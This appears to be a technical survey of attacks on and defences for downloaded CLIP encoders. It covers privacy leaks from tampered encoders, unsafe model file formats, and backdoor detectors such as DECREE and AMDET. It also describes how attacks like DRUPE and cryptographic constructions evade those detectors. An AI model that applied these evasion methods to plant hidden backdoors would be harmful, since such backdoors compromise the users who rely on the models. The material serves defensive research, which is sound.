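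Frozen use leaks less than full fine-tuning in both columns, but tampering raises its rate proportionally more, by a factor of over thirteen. The attack probably gives the targets unusual embeddings, which a head trained on them learns to compensate for. The three-point loss of accuracy under frozen use might make a user suspicious, but only if they had a clean encoder to compare.

An attacker who needs the exact images in advance can't discover new ones, but the tampering can also expose images the attacker didn't target. Wen and colleagues identified 66.4% of non-targeted training examples in a tampered language model, compared with 4.9% without tampering. The rate for targeted examples was 87.4%, and 32.6% when the same kind of model was trained with LoRA. Training fewer weights therefore seems to reduce the leak, but these results may not carry over to CLIP.

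### A frozen encoder can decide what the head stores

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn something broader about the training set, such as whether it contains any photos of a particular person. The attacker needs some photos of that person, but they need not be the ones the user has. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of this kind designed specifically for encoders that the user freezes.

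In a linear head, each weight connects one number of the embedding, $f_j(x)$, to the score of one class $k$. Training on an image $x$ changes that weight in proportion to

$$(p_k - y_k)\,f_j(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If $f_j(x)$ is zero, the weight doesn't change. The attacker therefore trains the encoder to set a chosen group of these numbers to zero unless the image shows the person. The head's weights for that group keep their starting values if the person is absent from the training data and change if the person is present. The encoder stores nothing, but it makes the head record the answer.

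Tian and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a classifier trained on some images with the property than to one trained on none. Guessing gives 0.5. When 10 of 10,000 training images had the property, the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.0 in five tests, compared with 0.49 to 0.59 for normal encoders. With 100 such images, the AUC was 1.0 in all five tests. The tampering lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

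The gender recognition test was the closest to frozen use with a linear head, because the user trained only the final classification layer on a MobileNetV2, a small convolutional encoder. In that test, the AUC for detecting specific people rose from 0.49 to 0.96 with 10 images. In the other four tests, which used ResNets, the user also trained the last block of layers.

The attack usually worked best when the attacker could read the trained weights. With only the classifier's confidence scores, the attack needed at least 50 images with the property to raise the AUC above 0.9.

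A user could easily notice that part of the embedding is nearly always zero, so Tian and colleagues made a less conspicuous version in which the numbers in that part take ordinary values and are larger when the property is present. Three standard outlier detectors flagged fewer than 10% of the images with the property in almost all tests. The AUC for gender recognition still exceeded 0.95 with at least 50 such images, but for smile detection it exceeded 0.78 only with at least 100.

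Full fine-tuning could weaken this attack because training may change which images activate the chosen part of the embedding. Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which layers the user will freeze, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning has this effect.

### Recovering images from the head of a clean classifier

A head can leak training images even when nobody has tampered with the encoder. By the formula above, each update adds a multiple of an image's embedding to the head's weights, so the trained weights for each class are their starting values plus a weighted sum of the training embeddings. Individual contributions to this sum are hard to separate when there are thousands of images, but may not be when there are only ten.

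Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, reconstructed training images from heads trained on 10 to 40 images. Their attacker has the head's weights and other images from the same population, and knows the encoder, the training method and the number of training images. The attacker trains about 2.6 million practice heads on small random sets, then trains a network to reconstruct one of a head's training images from its weights.

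A reconstruction counts as successful if it is close enough, pixel by pixel, to an image in the real training set. The attack can succeed by chance, for instance by producing a generic handwritten 7, so Maciazek and Allison also counted matches with other random training sets. The table gives the success rate for 10 training images, with the threshold set to allow a false-match rate of 1%.

| Frozen encoder | Pretraining | User's task | Successful reconstructions |
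|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, scaled down | Handwritten letters | Handwritten digits | 43.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 21.7% |
| WideResNet-50 | Attributes of celebrities' faces | Recognising one person | 38.5% |

The face result may overstate the attack's success, because the encoder's pretraining used the same collection of photos. The success rate on faces fell to 4.3% with 40 training images. When the attacker had only CIFAR100 images to prepare an attack on CIFAR10 classifiers, 17.1% of reconstructions succeeded, with 4.4% false matches.

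None of these encoders is CLIP, but a linear head on CLIP learns from the same kind of sum, so publishing a head trained on ten private photos may expose them. The attack would be much harder to use after full fine-tuning. The attacker would need to fine-tune millions of complete encoders as training examples for the reconstructing network, which would have to process around 90 million weights for each B/32 encoder. Full fine-tuning may still leak the images in other ways.

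### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can affect the finished model. A training method $M$ has this property with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Ignoring the small $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that adding or removing one image can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee offers hardly any protection.

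DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise before updating the weights. This noise should hide an image captured by a data trap. If the limit is 1, the gradient of a 3,072-number image averages about 0.018 per number, while the noise at the level Feng and Tramèr used has a standard deviation of 1.

Membership is harder to hide because the attacker needs only one yes-or-no answer and can combine evidence across many weights and training steps. Many developers accept a large $\varepsilon$ because they expect real attacks to achieve far less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered encoder undermines this assumption, even under frozen use. They designed a small convolutional encoder in which one number in the embedding is large for a target image and zero for all others. The target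 image then affects the head almost as much as DP-SGD permits.

With a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon$ = 8, the attack's leak was equivalent to an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.8. For stricter guarantees, the leak was between 64% and 73% of the guaranteed limit. The attacker only has to query the classifier with the target image before and after training. These figures were calculated for an idealised version of the attack, not measured as success rates in repeated trials. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any starting weights, but users of an untrusted encoder should assume that the actual leak could be nearly as large as a large $\varepsilon$ allows.

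The guarantee also covers only individual examples, not facts about the dataset as a whole. If ten photos show the same person, the bound for removing all ten is ten times the $\varepsilon$ for one. A fairly strict $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. DP-SGD may therefore do little to stop Tian and colleagues' attack.

DP-SGD lowers accuracy, most of all for small datasets, where each image has more influence on the result. Reducing Maciazek and Allison's attack to little better than chance lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with 10 training images and by slightly more than 10 points with 40, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR10. For the heads trained on 10 images, this required an $\varepsilon$ of about 7 on the digits and 15 on CIFAR10. A stronger formal guarantee would require more noise and would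 probably lower accuracy further.

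## Checking an encoder before use

Loading an encoder downloaded from a stranger may run malicious code on the user's computer, and the encoder's weights may contain a backdoor. Model hubs mainly check for malicious code. Researchers have built tools that search the weights for backdoors, but each tool looks for a particular kind.

### When loading a model runs code

Pickle, Python's usual tool for saving objects, stores a model's weights, and often a description of its network, as instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a malicious file can give an attacker access to the machine and still deliver a working encoder.

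*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular machine-learning frameworks save and load models. The table lists some of the options.

| Format | Contents | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted | Whole model, as a pickle | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode | Weights, as a pickle | PyTorch accepts only arrays of numbers and simple types |
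| TensorFlow SavedModel | Whole model, as a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| Keras, safe mode | Whole model, described in JSON | Keras tries to prevent it |
| ONNX | Whole model, as a graph of predefined operations | Unlikely |

PyTorch's weights-only mode is the most relevant to CLIP, which most people run in PyTorch. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, similarly stores only arrays of numbers and their names, types and shapes. With either option, the user has to get the network's code separately. If that code comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user still risks running malicious code. PyTorch Hub, for example, downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its Python code without scanning it. Using the CLIP code in an established library avoids both this risk and the backdoors that Briglia and colleagues hid in a model's code.

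Keras and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, both save the whole model. Their developers claim it loads safely because it is described in JSON, a text format that holds names and values but no program code. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in the two libraries, each of which let an attacker run any code through a model file.

The software that reads the JSON has to turn names back into Python objects, and it didn't check carefully enough which names to accept. A Keras file could name an ordinary system function in place of a layer, and Keras would run it. Version 3.9 fixed this by accepting only names from trusted modules, most of them Keras's own, but the researchers then got around the fix by using Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. Keras also silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older HDF5 format. Skops had two flaws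 in its name checks, and in some cases it also switched to an unsafe pickle loader without telling the user.

All six flaws now have fixes, but the fixes protect only people who update. Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary.

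Few people load CLIP through Keras or Skops, so these flaws affect few CLIP users. The study did not look for flaws in PyTorch's weights-only mode or in ONNX, so it doesn't show that either is free of them. But both give an attacker less to work with, because they accept far fewer kinds of content.

### What hub scanners catch

Of the five model hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documents any scanning of uploaded files. It runs a general antivirus program, a pickle scanner, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Each file's page shows the most severe verdict from these scans.

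With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Six of the malicious files used flaws the team had newly found, which had been public for several weeks. Four of the malicious files received the label "Unsafe", two received "Safe", and one got no final label because a scanner never finished. Two of the harmless files also received "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code, although they used it harmlessly.

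The two malicious files labelled "Safe" were in Skops's format, which none of the scanners supports. Protect AI's tool reported "No issue" for them instead of reporting that it couldn't read them. The pickle scanner missed a malicious pickle because of the file's extension and flagged it once the researchers renamed it.

Users seem to trust such labels. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 39 said that scanning by a hub would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. The word "safe" in a setting had a similar effect. 83% of respondents worried about malicious code with Keras's safe mode off, but only 15% did with it on. The difference is large, though the sample is small and not representative.

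Some files on model hubs are malicious, but how many is uncertain. Earlier research cited in the study found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face during three months of monitoring. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI's count is a poor estimate of the number of attacks because its tool flagged harmless files as suspicious in the test above.

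These scanners look for malicious code, not for backdoors in the weights. An encoder backdoored with BadEncoder and saved as plain arrays of numbers contains no such code, so it could receive a "Safe" label.

### What a hash or signature proves

A matching hash shows that the user has exactly the file the hash was computed from. A valid digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Neither tests how the encoder behaves. A provider's signature will be valid even if a dishonest provider backdoored the encoder or an honest one unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

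Hashes and signatures help most against a republisher who passes off an altered copy of CLIP as the original. The user needs to get the official hash from a source the republisher doesn't control, because the republisher can post a hash that matches the altered file.

Many republished encoders are only conversions to another file format, which changes the hash even if every weight stays the same. The user can check a conversion by loading both versions safely and comparing their weights. Small rounding differences are normal if the conversion lowered the numerical precision. But if someone has fine-tuned the encoder, for example on fashion items, its weights are supposed to differ from the original's, and comparing them can't reveal whether the changes include a backdoor. The user then has to rely on the publisher's reputation or search the encoder for a backdoor.

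### How DECREE searches for a backdoor

One way to search for a backdoor is to train a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier, but this works poorly when the user's task doesn't include the attacker's target. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao et al., 2023) tested an encoder backdoored so that the embeddings of triggered images resembled that of a photo of the digit one from SVHN, the house-number dataset. Three classifiers were trained on the encoder and scanned with Neural Cleanse. The anomaly index was 2.18 for the SVHN classifier, just above the threshold of 2, but only 1.23 for STL10 and 1.49 for traffic signs, so a user with either of those tasks would have concluded that the encoder was clean. In *BadEncoder*'s tests, Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on SVHN as well.

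MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples, would be impractical for large encoders because it requires 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models. Feng and colleagues put the time to make one backdoored encoder at 48 hours, so the 2,048 backdoored models alone would take a single machine 11 years.

Their own method, DECREE, needs no classifier, labels or knowledge of the target. It relies on a side effect of attacks like BadEncoder, which give all triggered images nearly the same embedding. In a backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to random CIFAR10 images raised their average cosine similarity to each other from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for any small pattern with this effect, in three steps:

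1. It starts with a random pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image $x$ becomes $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$.
2. It adjusts the mask and pattern to cover as little of the image as possible while keeping the embeddings of a batch of different images almost identical:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\ f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

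3. It divides the size of the mask by the largest size possible. If the result is below 0.1, it flags the encoder.

Here $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values and $N$ is the number of images in the batch. Almost any encoder will give different images the same embedding if the pattern covers enough of each image, since covering them completely makes the inputs identical. The check therefore depends on how little of each image the pattern needs to cover.

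A white square of 10 by 10 pixels covers 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR10 image, a share of 0.098. DECREE often finds a smaller pattern, because the encoder learns to respond to only part of the trigger. Its pattern had a share of 0.047 for one backdoored ResNet-18, compared with 0.154 for a clean one. In a CLIP example with larger images, the shares were 0.054 for the backdoored encoder and 0.167 for the clean one, although the real trigger covered only 0.011 of the image. DECREE's pattern can therefore separate the two encoders without faithfully copying the trigger.

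### DECREE's error rates

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The CLIP encoders used a ResNet-50. The attacker's target was an image in some of them, as in BadEncoder, and a set of captions in others, as in Carlini and Terzis's attack.

| Encoders | Clean ones flagged | Backdoored ones missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
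| ResNet-50, CIFAR10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP, image as target | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP, captions as target | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| Total | 2 of 111 | 3 of 333 |

In all three misses, the target was a set of captions about the digit one. Feng and colleagues suggest that with a set of captions, the embeddings of triggered images move towards several points, so they are less alike than with a single target image.

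DECREE doesn't depend much on the encoder's own training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so the search on CLIP had to use other images. DECREE also separated clean from backdoored encoders pretrained on CIFAR10 when it used images from STL10.

These error rates are very low, but the test favoured DECREE in some ways. It included only strong backdoors, and those with an image as their target had to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. The CLIP encoders all came from one OpenAI download, which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results show little about how often DECREE would flag a clean encoder with different training. Even if the 24 clean encoders were independent, the absence of false alarms among them would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 12%.

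The more serious limit is that DECREE assumes the trigger is a patch. It missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image. TransTroj and BadVision both use faint patterns over the whole image and succeed more than 90% of the time in most tests. These results contradict Feng and colleagues' conclusion that such triggers can hardly succeed against encoders trained without labels. They had put two image-wide triggers other than CTRL's into BadEncoder's procedure, and the ASR was only about 10%. DECREE also failed to flag any model backdoored with Poison-then-Hide.

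### DRUPE, an attack that spreads out the embeddings

An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to make the embeddings of triggered images less similar. Feng and colleagues tested the simplest version of this attack, which adds a penalty to BadEncoder's loss for similarity among those embeddings.

| Weight of the penalty | ASR | Share covered by DECREE's pattern | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 0.056 | Yes |
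| 0.5 | 93.60% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.90% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.00% | 0.276 | No |

This attacker had to give up about 30 points of attack success to evade detection. Feng and colleagues explain that the two goals conflict because images that are all close to one target are also close to each other.

The conflict is weaker than it sounds, however. Scale the embeddings to length 1, and suppose that each triggered embedding $v_i$ has a cosine similarity of $c$ to the target embedding $r$. Their average similarity to each other is the squared length of their mean $\bar v$, and

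$$\|\bar v\|^2 \ \ge\ (\bar v \cdot r)^2 = c^2$$

With $c$ at 0.98, the average similarity between triggered images can be as low as 0.96, below the 0.99 that DECREE requires. The real trigger would then fail DECREE's constraint, and the search would have to return a larger pattern. An attacker can lower the average further by using several targets. If the triggered images are split equally among three reference images whose similarity to each other is 0.6, the average over all pairs is only about 0.73, even if the embeddings within each group are identical.

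*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents DRUPE, an attack that exploits this. Five of the paper's six authors also worked on DECREE. The attacker needs no more than BadEncoder requires.

DRUPE first deals with the fact that BadEncoder puts triggered images in a region of their own. Tao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.1073 between the embeddings of clean and triggered images in a BadEncoder model, compared with 0.0075 between two random sets of clean images. DRUPE adds a loss term that reduces this distance. Training could satisfy that term by squeezing all embeddings together, which would ruin the encoder, so DRUPE divides the distance $d$ by the spread of the clean embeddings $\sigma$:

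$$L_{\text{diff}} = \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Shrinking every embedding by half would halve both numbers and leave the loss unchanged. The loss falls only if the embeddings of triggered images move in among those of clean images.

DRUPE then spreads the embeddings of triggered images across the target class. It makes about 50 cropped and recoloured copies of each reference picture, keeps the embeddings of different pictures' copies apart, and pulls each triggered image's embedding towards that of the nearest copy. A further term pushes the triggered images' embeddings away from each other. Unlike the simple penalty in Feng and colleagues' test, this allows triggered images many acceptable positions, all of which a user's classifier head should assign to the target class.

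Tao and colleagues report that their DRUPE attack cut the distance between clean and triggered images to about a tenth of that in earlier attacks, and the similarity among triggered images to about a third. Its attack success rate and clean accuracy were comparable to those of the earlier attacks. The DECREE detector caught BadEncoder, Carlini and Terzis's attack and two others, but missed DRUPE. This result is fairly convincing because the testers included people who had built DECREE and presumably knew how to run it properly.

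They also argue that even a defender who knows about DRUPE would rarely find its trigger. With three reference pictures, a search might work if it used 15 images that all move to the same reference. The chance that 15 random images do so is $(1/3)^{14}$, or about 1 in 5 million. A determined defender could improve these odds by sorting the images into groups before searching, but Tao and colleagues tried grouping the clean images and report that it didn't reveal the backdoor either.

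Later attack papers make similar claims. *Backdooring Self Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that existing detectors struggle with its poisoned encoders, and *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports strong resistance to existing defences. Both results come from the attacks' own designers, who have an incentive to publish the settings in which detectors fail. Even so, a clean result from DECREE is good evidence only of the absence of backdoors that use a visible patch and weren't designed to evade the detector.

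### AMDET, a detector for text encoders

DECREE can't search for text triggers because it works by gradually adjusting pixel values, which doesn't work for words. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AMDET to search for them. AMDET assumes an attacker has fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder so that any sentence containing a certain word or phrase gets the embedding of, for example, "cat".

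A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger draws most of the network's attention, and the vectors of the other tokens become similar to each other. Wang and colleagues call this assimilation. In sentences with a trigger, the average similarity between tokens was typically about 0.8, much higher than in ordinary sentences.

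AMDET searches for an input that causes assimilation. It inserts a vector, rather than actual words, at the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts and optimises that vector. One loss term rewards similarity between the tokens, and another rewards moving the sentence away from its normal embedding. A third rewards disagreement with a trusted model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, on the same altered sentence. In a test without this comparison, AMDET detected none of the backdoored models.

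The search also succeeded on OpenAI's CLIP, which nobody is known to have tampered with. When Wang and colleagues fed the resulting vector to an image generator, it produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. They call this a natural backdoor and compare it to the perturbations that fool a clean image classifier. To avoid flagging clean models for natural backdoors, AMDET also examines how the loss changes around the vector it has found. The loss usually rises smoothly around an intentional backdoor but changes irregularly around a natural one.

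In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean fine-tuned models, an average of 91.87% of the models AMDET flagged had a backdoor (precision), and it found 88.89% of the backdoored models (recall). The results differed greatly between model families. If the clean models were divided evenly among the test settings, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP models and none of the clean SigLIP models, but it missed about a fifth of the SigLIP backdoors. Its precision on CLIP was about 87% in the main results but 75.65% in the paper's tests of individual settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

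AMDET still detected about 97% of backdoored models when the attacker trained the backdoor to avoid assimilation. These models had an attack success rate of 97.5%.

A text trigger is a lesser threat to an image classifier. It can't affect a head trained on image embeddings, and in zero-shot use it would have to be a word the user is likely to put in a caption. AMDET is more useful for image search and image generation, where strangers supply the text.

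### CLIP-Inspector and prompt tuning

Some customers give their data to an outside firm, which adapts CLIP for them and returns a finished classifier. The firm may use prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and instead learns what to put in the captions. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a small added network takes each image's embedding and generates part of the caption for that image, as vectors instead of words.

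A dishonest firm can put the backdoor in this small network. The trigger then barely moves the image embedding, but it changes the captions so that the target class matches best. DECREE would find nothing, and the image encoder's weights would match OpenAI's official ones, because the encoder is genuine.

CLIP-Inspector therefore scans the finished classifier. For each class $c$, it looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ that makes unrelated images look like that class, by maximising the average of

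$$s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne c}\, s_k(x+\delta)$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the caption for class $k$. No colour value may change by more than 4/255. A backdoored class should stand out in two ways, because the pattern succeeds on more images and the search reaches a better value. CLIP-Inspector combines the two into one score per class and flags the model if any class lies at least two standard deviations above the average.

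Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector labeled 47 of the 50 correctly. It missed two backdoors and flagged one clean model, which classified types of aircraft. All three errors were on tasks where the classes are hard to tell apart.

These tests mostly used 50 candidate classes, so they wouldn't show a weakness in the scoring rule. In a group of $n$ scores, none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average. With two classes, the maximum is 1, so CLIP-Inspector could never flag a classifier that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" at its default threshold of 2. With many classes, it could instead flag clean models. If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a normal distribution, at least one would exceed the threshold about two thirds of the time. Only one of ten clean models was flagged, so real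 scores evidently exceed it less often, but ten models are too few to be sure. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using known clean and backdoored models.

Without modification, CLIP-Inspector also correctly identified all the tested CLIP models whose image encoders had been poisoned by full fine-tuning, with three kinds of trigger. It has also detected Poison-then-Hide in CLIP. It may therefore be useful well beyond prompt tuning, as long as the user can give it a list of classes that includes the attacker's target.

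### Data, time and false alarms

The table compares the three detectors. Their designers ran them on different models and hardware, so the times are only a rough guide.

| | DECREE | AMDET | CLIP-Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it looks | Image encoder | Text encoder | Finished CLIP classifier |
| Trigger it assumes | Patch in the image | Word or phrase | Pattern in the image, including faint ones |
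| What it needs | About 1,000 unlabelled images | 4,000 prompts and a trusted model | 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of classes |
| Time per scan | 15 to 20 seconds for small ResNets | About 5.6 minutes | Under an hour for 50 classes |
| Clean models flagged | 2 of 111 | About 13% for CLIP, none for SigLIP | 1 of 10 |
| Backdoored models missed | 3 of 333 | 11% on average | 2 of 40 |

All three scans need access to the weights, which anyone who downloads an encoder has. None needs labelled data, and even the slowest takes little compute compared with training a classifier for a serious application. DECREE is fast partly because it searches for one pattern per encoder, whereas CLIP-Inspector searches for one per class.

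False alarms are a bigger practical problem than the cost. Suppose one in 1,000 encoders on a hub has a backdoor. If the hub scanned 1,000 encoders with DECREE, it would catch the bad one but also flag about 18 clean ones, assuming the false-alarm rate in the table held. With AMDET's rate on CLIP, it would flag about 130 clean ones. People would then have to examine each flagged encoder. A single user can usually choose another encoder instead.

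A negative result is harder to interpret. DECREE and AMDET examine different encoders, and a CLIP model that passes both may still contain an image-wide trigger or a backdoor like DRUPE's. A dormant backdoor may become active only after the user's training, so a user who fine-tunes has reason to scan the finished classifier as well. These tools also don't search for data traps or the other privacy attacks, which don't need a trigger that changes the classifier's answer.

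### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but they face a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their first construction uses a digital signature and works for any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. If there is one, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only send inputs to the model has practically no chance of finding an input on which it differs from the clean version in a realistic amount of time.

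This proof doesn't cover someone who can read the weights and code, as the user of a downloaded encoder can. The signature check has to be somewhere in the model, and an unusual block of computation might reveal it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model in which the first layer is fixed random numbers and only the rest is trained. The attacker picks those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

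Unlike this model, CLIP has all its layers changed by training, so it has no large set of supposedly random weights in which to hide a pattern, and nobody has extended the proof to networks like CLIP. The theorem also concerns complete classifiers with a known task, whereas someone who tampers with an encoder has to anticipate a head that doesn't exist yet. The proof doesn't show that DRUPE or any other practical attack is undetectable, and a future detector might well find these attacks.

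Goldwasser and colleagues' results rule out a universal detector that certifies any model as free of backdoors, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. A user who can't trust the source of an encoder may therefore do better to weaken any backdoor it might contain without first finding it. The results leave this option open, because a backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable.

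## Repairing a suspect encoder and filtering its inputs

A user who can't rule out a backdoor can try to weaken it without finding it. Repairs change the encoder or correct its output, while filters inspect each image as it arrives. The options depend mainly on whether the user has clean data, a second, trusted encoder, or enough computing power to train every layer.

| What the user has | Repair | Cleaned encoder for frozen use? |
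|---|---|---|
| Clean image-caption pairs and the compute to train all of CLIP | Further contrastive training with an extra loss | Yes |
| Clean images and the compute to train a new encoder | Distillation | Yes |
| Trusted encoders of other kinds | Correction of each embedding | No, but the correction works with a frozen encoder |
| Labelled data they don't trust and the compute for a few layers | Retraining the least trusted parts of the encoder | Yes, but fitted to one task |
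| Clean labelled data and the compute for all layers | Full fine-tuning | No, the repair is part of training the classifier |

Contrastive repair and distillation take a lot of computing power, but an organisation could do either once and share the result with many users. Those users would then have to trust that organisation not to plant a new backdoor.

### CleanCLIP and a more selective version

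*CleanCLIP* fine-tunes a suspect CLIP model on clean image-caption pairs. It keeps CLIP's normal loss, which compares images with captions, and adds a loss that compares images with images and captions with captions. Write $x_i$ for an image, $\tilde x_i$ for an altered copy of it, $t_i$ and $\tilde t_i$ for a caption and its reworded copy, and $s$ for the similarity of two embeddings. The added loss is

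$$L_{\text{within}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,\tilde x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_i,\tilde x_k)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(t_i,\tilde t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(t_i,\tilde t_k)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction grows as an image's embedding moves towards that of its own altered copy and away from those of other images. Increasing it trains the image encoder to separate images by their content, regardless of their captions. A poisoned encoder instead groups triggered images by their shared patch. But the clean data doesn't contain the patch, so CleanCLIP, like ordinary fine-tuning, works only if the changes to the weights also alter the encoder's response to the trigger.

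Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, try to choose the clean pairs more carefully. Their method, EftCLIP, looks for classes that the backdoor has affected. The backdoored CLIP first lists the objects it recognises in an image. A separate segmentation model, which outlines the objects named in a prompt, then searches for each of them, and CLIP classifies the regions it finds. If $L$ is CLIP's list for the whole image, $S$ the objects the segmentation model finds and $R$ CLIP's labels for the separate regions, the suspicious labels are

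$$P = L \setminus (S \cup R)$$

For a triggered photo of a boat, $L$ might be "umbrella, boat, river", while $S$ and $R$ contain only "boat" and "river", which leaves "umbrella", the attacker's target. EftCLIP counts the real objects that appear in such images and adds more clean pairs about them to the fine-tuning data.

The table shows zero-shot results on ImageNet for two backdoored models.

| Model | Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
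|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | None | 58.40% | 94.60% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | CleanCLIP | 57.00% | 17.00% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | EftCLIP | 58.20% | 13.87% |
| CLIP trained on 3 million pairs | None | 19.04% | 99.94% |
| CLIP trained on 3 million pairs | CleanCLIP | 18.10% | 10.60% |
| CLIP trained on 3 million pairs | EftCLIP | 19.42% | 9.70% |

EftCLIP's advantage over CleanCLIP is small. It also doesn't clearly need less data, since it used 250,000 pairs for OpenAI's model and 100,000 for the smaller one, the same number as the clean training in the BadCLIP tests.

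EftCLIP also needs images that contain the trigger. It flagged between 87.4% and 90.1% of triggered images, but Hossain and colleagues had added the trigger to those images. A downstream user with only clean images would have no triggered images to find. The method is better suited to a provider who still has the poisoned pretraining data, but even then CLIP's ordinary mistakes could cause similar mismatches.

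Both methods produce an encoder that a user can freeze, but these results cover only zero-shot use. We can infer little from them about trained heads, because the BadNets patch hardly affected a linear head in the BadCLIP tests even before any repair. CleanCLIP is a reasonable repair for simple poisoning, but it works poorly against backdoors designed to survive it and only slightly weakened BadCLIP.

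### Distillation and what the student leaves behind

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. To repair an encoder, the defender uses the suspect encoder $f'$ as the teacher and trains a student $g$ on a set $D$ of clean images. The simplest loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\|g(x)-f'(x)\|^2$$

The student copies how the teacher represents ordinary images. It should lose the backdoor because it isn't trained on the teacher's response to the trigger.

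How well distillation works depends heavily on the student's starting weights. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, the loss is already zero and training leaves the backdoor in place. If it starts with random weights, it inherits no backdoor but has to learn everything from a small set of clean images. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, got the best results by first training a new encoder on the clean images by itself and then training it to imitate the teacher.

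Among the four teachers and six losses compared, the best results came from fine-tuning the teacher on clean data first and using a loss that matches attention maps, which record where in an image the network responds strongly. The tests covered BadEncoder and an attack that poisons unlabelled pretraining images, using CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB and SVHN. Overall, distillation reduced the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51% and clean accuracy by 6.35%. Some of the remaining 27.51% is the natural rate of the target class, but it is still too high for most users to rely on distillation.

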